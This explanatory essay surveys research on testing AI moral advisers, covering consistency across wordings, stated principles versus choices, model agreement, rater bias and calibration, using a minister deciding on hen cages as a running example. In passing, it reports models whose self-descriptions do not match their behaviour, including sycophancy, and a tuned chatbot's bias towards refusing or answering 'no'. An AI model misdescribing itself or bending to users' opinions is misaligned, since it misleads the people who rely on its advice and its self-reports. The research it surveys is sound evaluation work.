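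Averaging over both orders of the options is a sensible way to cancel out a preference for the first one, so the averages may reflect a real tendency. But the minister asks her question once, in one order, and she can't tell from the average which answer she will get.

All five models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them look worse than an adviser that thinks at length. Wasson and colleagues also point out that a model could pass their test through a process with no moral content.

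### Comparing stated principles with choices

An adviser can choose consistently and still describe its principles wrongly. Suppose it tells the minister that a unit of animal suffering counts half as much as a unit of human benefit. In separate conversations, her staff could ask it about policies that each cause 100 units of animal suffering and bring people between 1 and 100 units of benefit. By its stated principle, it should start to approve once the benefit passes 50. If it starts at 10, its choices imply that animal suffering counts only a tenth as much as human benefit, and either its choices or its account of them must be wrong.

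Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models a questionnaire about their attitudes and intentions, then tested them for risk-taking, sycophancy (going along with other people's opinions), honesty in stating confidence, and implicit bias. When the questionnaire and the test were in the same conversation, the correlation between them averaged 0.40 across the first three tests, about as high as researchers find in people, and was strongest for honesty, at 0.67. For implicit bias it was −0.59, so a model tended to show more bias when it had reported a stronger intention to avoid it.

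The correlation across the four tests differed widely between models. It was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often did the opposite of what it had said.

When a model's description of itself matches its behaviour within one conversation, the match may only reflect the model's access to its earlier words, so Kocielnik and colleagues also put the questionnaire and the test in separate conversations. Models' self-descriptions were still somewhat related to their behaviour on honesty and implicit bias, but the relation collapsed for sycophancy. Telling a model to play a particular character made its self-descriptions more stable without making its behaviour match them. The minister's adviser may therefore say that it won't bend to her opinions and still do so the next day.

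The study also found that models' answers about a specific action in a specific setting predicted their behaviour, while their answers about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. So she would probably learn more by asking whether the adviser would approve a certain kind of policy than whether it cares about animals. But the tests didn't cover moral principles as such, so the figures don't show how closely models follow the principles they state.

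Researchers can also compare how hard a model says a choice is with how it chooses. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* describes a study by Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu that used three kinds of trade-off. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as workers' safety against the environment. A routine trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as a shorter commute against higher pay.

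People find tragic trade-offs, such as human safety against education, the hardest. They find taboo ones, which involve profit, the easiest, because few think profit should win. Versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude that Kidd now calls outdated rated the difficulty in the same order. Their answers to routine trade-offs varied, but in tragic ones they almost always chose human safety over the environment, education or employment. Kidd concludes that the models' ambivalence is "purely superficial".

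He may well be right, although a person can agonise over a decision and still make it the same way every time. A surgeon might find it dreadful to choose between patients but always treat the sickest first. The minister could test this further by changing the amounts at stake. If her adviser called the choice between hens and food prices very hard but took the same side whether prices would rise by 50% or by a tenth of a percent, it probably wouldn't be weighing one against the other.

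Hubbard and colleagues would prefer models to explain that a tragic trade-off is morally ambiguous, without recommending an option. That would prevent some false reassurance, but the adviser would then make no choices for the minister to compare with what it says.

### Checking the facts inside moral advice

When advice mixes factual and moral claims, the staff can separate the claims and check as many as possible. A briefing in favour of a cage ban might include the claims that cages cause a large share of broken bones, that a ban would raise the price of eggs by 8%, and that sparing the hens is worth the cost. The staff can't check the third claim, but they can check the first two and see how much of the case depends on any that turn out to be wrong.

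The check is stronger if the adviser says in advance which facts would change its mind. Suppose it says it would oppose the ban if egg prices rose by more than 15%. The ministry then tries the ban in one region, and prices rise by 20%. An honest adviser might still support the ban because it had overlooked something earlier. But if it kept replacing failed reasons with new ones, the staff would have grounds to suspect that it hadn't reached its conclusion from the facts.

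Checking the claims in a briefing won't reveal which facts the adviser left out or never noticed. Most research doesn't test whether models notice the relevant facts. *Beyond Verdicts*, a review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the AAAI conference on AI in 2026, examined 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. In almost all of them, the testers gave the model a scenario in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant details. The review found only one paper that made a model find those details in a raw stream of information, and only three that tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. A model could do very well on the usual tests and still fail to notice, on page 40 of a report about cheap feed, that the feed makes hens ill.

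And advisers that agree on every fact can still disagree about the weight of animal suffering, as the minister's two did.

### Agreement between models

The minister might also ask models from several developers her question and see whether they agree. In *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) gave ethical dilemmas to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2 and DeepSeek R1. The models mostly reached the same decisions but differed in how well they explained them and which moral considerations they put first.

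Agreement among models is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Suppose five models each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no moral question correctly. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the chance that they are right is about 88% (0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵)). If all five took their answer from the same source, the chance is still 60%. If the minister thinks there is an 80% chance that they share a source and a 20% chance that they are independent, their agreement should raise her confidence only from 60% to about 61%.

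Neuman and colleagues assume that all seven models learned from nearly the same web text. One of the seven, Perplexity, draws on other companies' models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it hardly counts as a separate opinion. Cheung's team found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta shared a tendency to answer "no", so if all three told the minister "no", their agreement might be due to the wording of her question.

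Developers could make agreement between models more informative by training them on texts from different countries, centuries or political traditions. If a model trained only on old Indian texts and another trained only on modern American ones gave pigs similar moral weight, that would be stronger evidence than agreement among seven models trained on the same web pages. But the two sets of texts could still share a bias, because almost all the writers in any collection will have benefited from using animals.

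Disagreement between models can be more useful. If the models are trained on much the same text, Neuman and colleagues expect differences in their ethics to come mainly from how each company fine-tunes its model and filters its replies. The minister could then ask the companies what they did. Differences between versions of one model can be useful in the same way. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Since the dilemmas were the same, something about the model must have changed, though this doesn't show whether the new advice was better or worse.

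### Forecasting what people will conclude

Evaluators can score an adviser's forecasts of moral opinion like any other forecasts, as in the example of the 200 citizens who spent a month studying animal farming. Such a forecast tests whether the adviser can predict how people will respond to evidence and argument, as well as whether it knows current opinion.

Even so, the ministry should compare the adviser's score with that of a forecaster who always predicts that people won't change their minds. Most people don't, so this forecaster will usually be right. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?" twice. In between, one randomly chosen group saw only how other users had voted. In that group, 15.9% of judgements weakened, meaning that people changed their verdict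 or became less confident. A forecaster who always predicted no weakening would have been right 84% of the time.

The same experiment shows why a group's conclusion may be a poor guide to what reflection supports. Judgements weakened at a rate of 5.3% among participants who saw nothing about other people's views, and at three times that rate among those who saw the share of users on each side but no arguments. Judgements also changed more often among participants who saw only how certain each side was. So an adviser could predict the citizens' conclusions well just by knowing which side would have the majority. The ministry could reduce this effect by having the citizens record their views privately and hiding the totals until the end, though people who talk for a month will learn roughly what the others think.

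The forecast also depends on whose conclusions count. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give medical advice from an ethicist's judgements of sample cases. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it would give a doctor the same advice as the ethicist who trained it.

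*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares predicting people's moral views with predicting their answers to mathematical questions. A system that predicted the mathematical answers perfectly would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and a system that predicted moral views perfectly could reproduce moral errors in the same way. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared models with people on nine preferences about whom a driverless car should spare, including whether to favour high-status people over low-status people. If the public did favour high-status people, a model that matched the public exactly would have copied a prejudice.

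Testers could also ask models to predict moral changes that have already happened, much as Shulman proposes asking them to predict later science. For example, they could train a model only on texts from before 1930 and ask it which common practices of that time people would condemn in 2000. They could then check its predictions against opinion surveys, laws and newspapers. The earlier trials of historical models covered physics and dated events, so they don't show how well such models would predict moral change.

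Choosing the questions would be difficult. If testers included only changes they approve of, such as the spread of women's rights, a model could score well by always predicting that people will show more concern for others. But moral opinion and practice have also changed in ways that many people now regret. In the decades after 1930, farmers in many countries moved most of their laying hens into cages, and the public largely accepted it. A model that predicted this should get full credit for accuracy, but its prediction would be no reason to think that caging hens was right.

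A good score would still be somewhat useful to the minister. An adviser that could tell from old texts which moral arguments would survive a century of criticism might also recognise weak arguments in current debates. But it might equally have got its score by learning to predict which groups were about to gain power.

### Why high ratings are not a check on truth

One way to test moral advice is to ask people how good they think it is, and chatbots often do well on this test. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy,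 thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that students, ethical experts and 100 people recruited online found no significant difference in value between the columnist Appiah's advice and that of the older GPT-4. In the article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people who read a dilemma quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought, and that their average opinion isn't obviously more reliable than his.

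An example shows how a worse adviser can get higher ratings. Suppose that raters approve of advice only when they agree with it, and that 70% of them favour the same side on each of ten moral questions. Suppose also that this majority is right on eight of the ten. An adviser that always takes the majority's side will get 70% approval, while one that answers all ten questions correctly will get 70% on eight and 30% on two, an average of 62%.

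Ratings also depend on style. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral choices written by people and by two models from the GPT-3.5 family. How much they agreed with a text depended partly on its length, typos and use of first-person pronouns. They also agreed less if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* likewise attributes GPT-4's good ratings in an earlier study to its writing style. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tried to hold style constant in a pilot comparison with Appiah by giving GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate. That makes the comparison fairer, but the ratings still measure readers' opinions of the advice rather than whether it is right.

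The worst problem is that training on ratings may create moral faults. In their last study, Cheung and her colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Only the version Meta had tuned as a chatbot was strongly biased towards inaction and answering "no". The other two were the untuned model and a version that other developers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, Cheung and her colleagues warn that the preferences of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

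A rater who reads one thoughtful answer about cages can't see that the model would have recommended the opposite if the question had been put the other way round. A tester who compares the answers to both versions can see this without having any opinion about cages. Ratings can still expose advice that nearly everyone finds appalling, but they seem a poor way to find faults in advice that reads well.

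### Proposals for testing moral competence

Researchers mostly test models' moral judgements by comparing them with human opinion. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers and found that 52 scored models against a reference standard, ranging from crowdsourced opinions to expert judgements. Only 28 tested whether models judged similar or repeated cases consistently, and only 10 tested whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning that it fell within acceptable moral limits even if it didn't match a particular answer.

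The reviewers think that reasonable people can disagree on many moral questions, which may have no single correct answer. They want testers to give models raw information instead of tidy scenarios, and to judge the models' reasoning, not just their verdicts. Testers would check whether answers are consistent and reasonable instead of comparing them with a known correct answer. They would also test steerability, a model's ability to reason within different ethical frameworks on request.

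These changes would make tests more like an adviser's work, but they would not answer the minister's main question. A panel might well decide that weights of 0.01 and 0.5 are both acceptable, and someone would have to choose the panel. Steerability would be useful if she wanted to hear the best Kantian and utilitarian cases for a ban. But as an adviser gets better at arguing from any framework it is given, its arguments reveal less about its own view.

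In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their main worry, the "facsimile problem", which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

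UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, describes the proposed tests with help from Joshua May, a co-author of the paper. Models have probably been trained on the standard dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them, so testers need new cases that are hard to answer from memory. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own child's half-brother. Testers should also repeat each case in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

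The proposal goes beyond rewording by having testers change some details that matter morally and others that don't, to see whether the model responds only to the ones that matter. A lie may be fine because it keeps a surprise party secret, but not because it is told on a Tuesday. In the minister's case, the adviser's view of cages should change if the hens have a rare condition that prevents them from feeling pain, but not if the day of the week is different. An adviser that always recommends a ban would fail this test because its advice would stay the same even for hens that can't feel pain, a flaw that rewording the question would never reveal.

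This is probably the most informative check of the adviser's moral judgement available to the minister, but the testers must already know which details matter. Nearly everyone agrees that pain matters and that whether it's a Tuesday doesn't. But a large part of what she wants to find out is whether it matters that the animal is a pig rather than a dog or a child. Haas and colleagues also accept that norms differ between cultures, and suggest that the world may need culturally specific tests. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

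Some researchers are trying to test moral competence without using human answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring it by structural conditions, before anyone decides which values a model should have. One such condition is transitivity, which Wasson and colleagues tested. This approach avoids treating popular opinion as the truth, but a model can meet structural conditions whatever its values are.

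Other studies score the reasoning itself. *MoReBench* (Chiu, 2026) reports that scores on existing tests of mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning don't predict how well models reason about morality. It also found that models tended to favour particular moral theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, possibly as a side effect of their training. The first finding is some of the most direct evidence against inferring moral skill from skill on checkable questions, but it isn't decisive. A score for moral reasoning depends on someone's view of what good moral reasoning is, so an adviser with an unusual but correct view might score badly.

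### Confidence that matches opinion and confidence that matches truth

Suppose the adviser says it is 70% confident that keeping hens in cages is wrong. When it has given 70% confidence on questions about crop yields, it has been right about 70% of the time. On a moral question, 70% confidence could mean that claims the adviser finds this convincing are true 70% of the time, or only that about 70% of people would agree with the claim.

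A tester could easily train an adviser to match opinion and score it on how well it does. Chen and colleagues collected 54,827 verdicts on their 135 dilemmas, so they know what share of commenters blamed each poster. An adviser that stated 70% whenever 70% of commenters blamed the poster would be perfectly calibrated to their disagreement.

If an adviser's confidence in a moral answer matches the share of people who give that answer, its calibration to the truth depends on how often the majority is right. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, 70% of people give the same answer and the adviser states 70% confidence in it. If the majority is right on 90 questions, the adviser is underconfident and its Brier score is 0.13. If the majority is right on only 40, the adviser is badly overconfident and its score is 0.33, even though its confidence matches human opinion equally well in both cases.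 In a society where 95% of people accepted slavery, such an adviser would have been 95% confident that slavery was acceptable.

An adviser whose figure matches people's opinions could also mislead the minister if she takes the figure for the adviser's own judgement. She already knows that people disagree about cages and has presumably allowed for that. If the adviser's 70% only summarises that disagreement, she will count it twice. The figure may well sway her, since Chen and colleagues found that people's judgements shift when they see only how others voted.

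Calibration might carry over to moral questions if the adviser bases its confidence on signs of possible error that apply to ethics as well as farming. These could include having little information about a subject, finding strong objections to its answer, or reaching a different answer each time it works through the problem. Developers could test for this by training an adviser's calibration on some subjects and scoring it on very different ones where it had received no feedback. If it stayed well calibrated on questions of history, law and medicine where evidence was limited and experts disagreed, that would be some reason to take its moral doubts about pigs seriously.

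A sign of error on one subject may not be a sign of error on another, and people normally need feedback to find out. When the adviser reaches the same answer about crop yields by five routes, it is usually right, because the routes draw on different data. If it reaches the same answer to a moral question about pigs by five routes, all five may begin with the same intuition from its training text. The adviser would be just as confident, and no result would ever correct it. Calibration on unfamiliar checkable subjects is therefore better evidence than calibration on familiar ones, but no experiment with known answers can establish that the adviser is also calibrated on moral questions.

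Part of the Brier score, however, doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose the adviser gives several probabilities *pᵢ* for the same claim in different wordings, with an average of *p̄*, and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then

mean of (*pᵢ* − *o*)² = (*p̄* − *o*)² + mean of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The minister can't calculate (*p̄* − *o*)² for a pure moral claim, but she can calculate the other term, which measures how much the adviser's confidence varies with the wording. Suppose the adviser leans towards "no". When asked how likely it is that caging hens is wrong, it says 30%. When asked in another conversation how likely it is that caging hens is permissible, it says 40%, which implies a 60% chance that it is wrong. The average of 30% and 60% is 45%, and each answer is 0.15 away from it, so the variation adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the adviser's score. Giving a 45% chance that caging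 hens is wrong both times would have improved the score by that amount, whether or not it is wrong.

As long as each claim is either true or false, the ministry could calculate this penalty over hundreds of moral questions and use it to compare advisers, without using a committee or opinion poll as a substitute for the truth. But an adviser could reduce this part of its score to zero by always giving the same figure for a claim, whether that figure was 5% or 95%.
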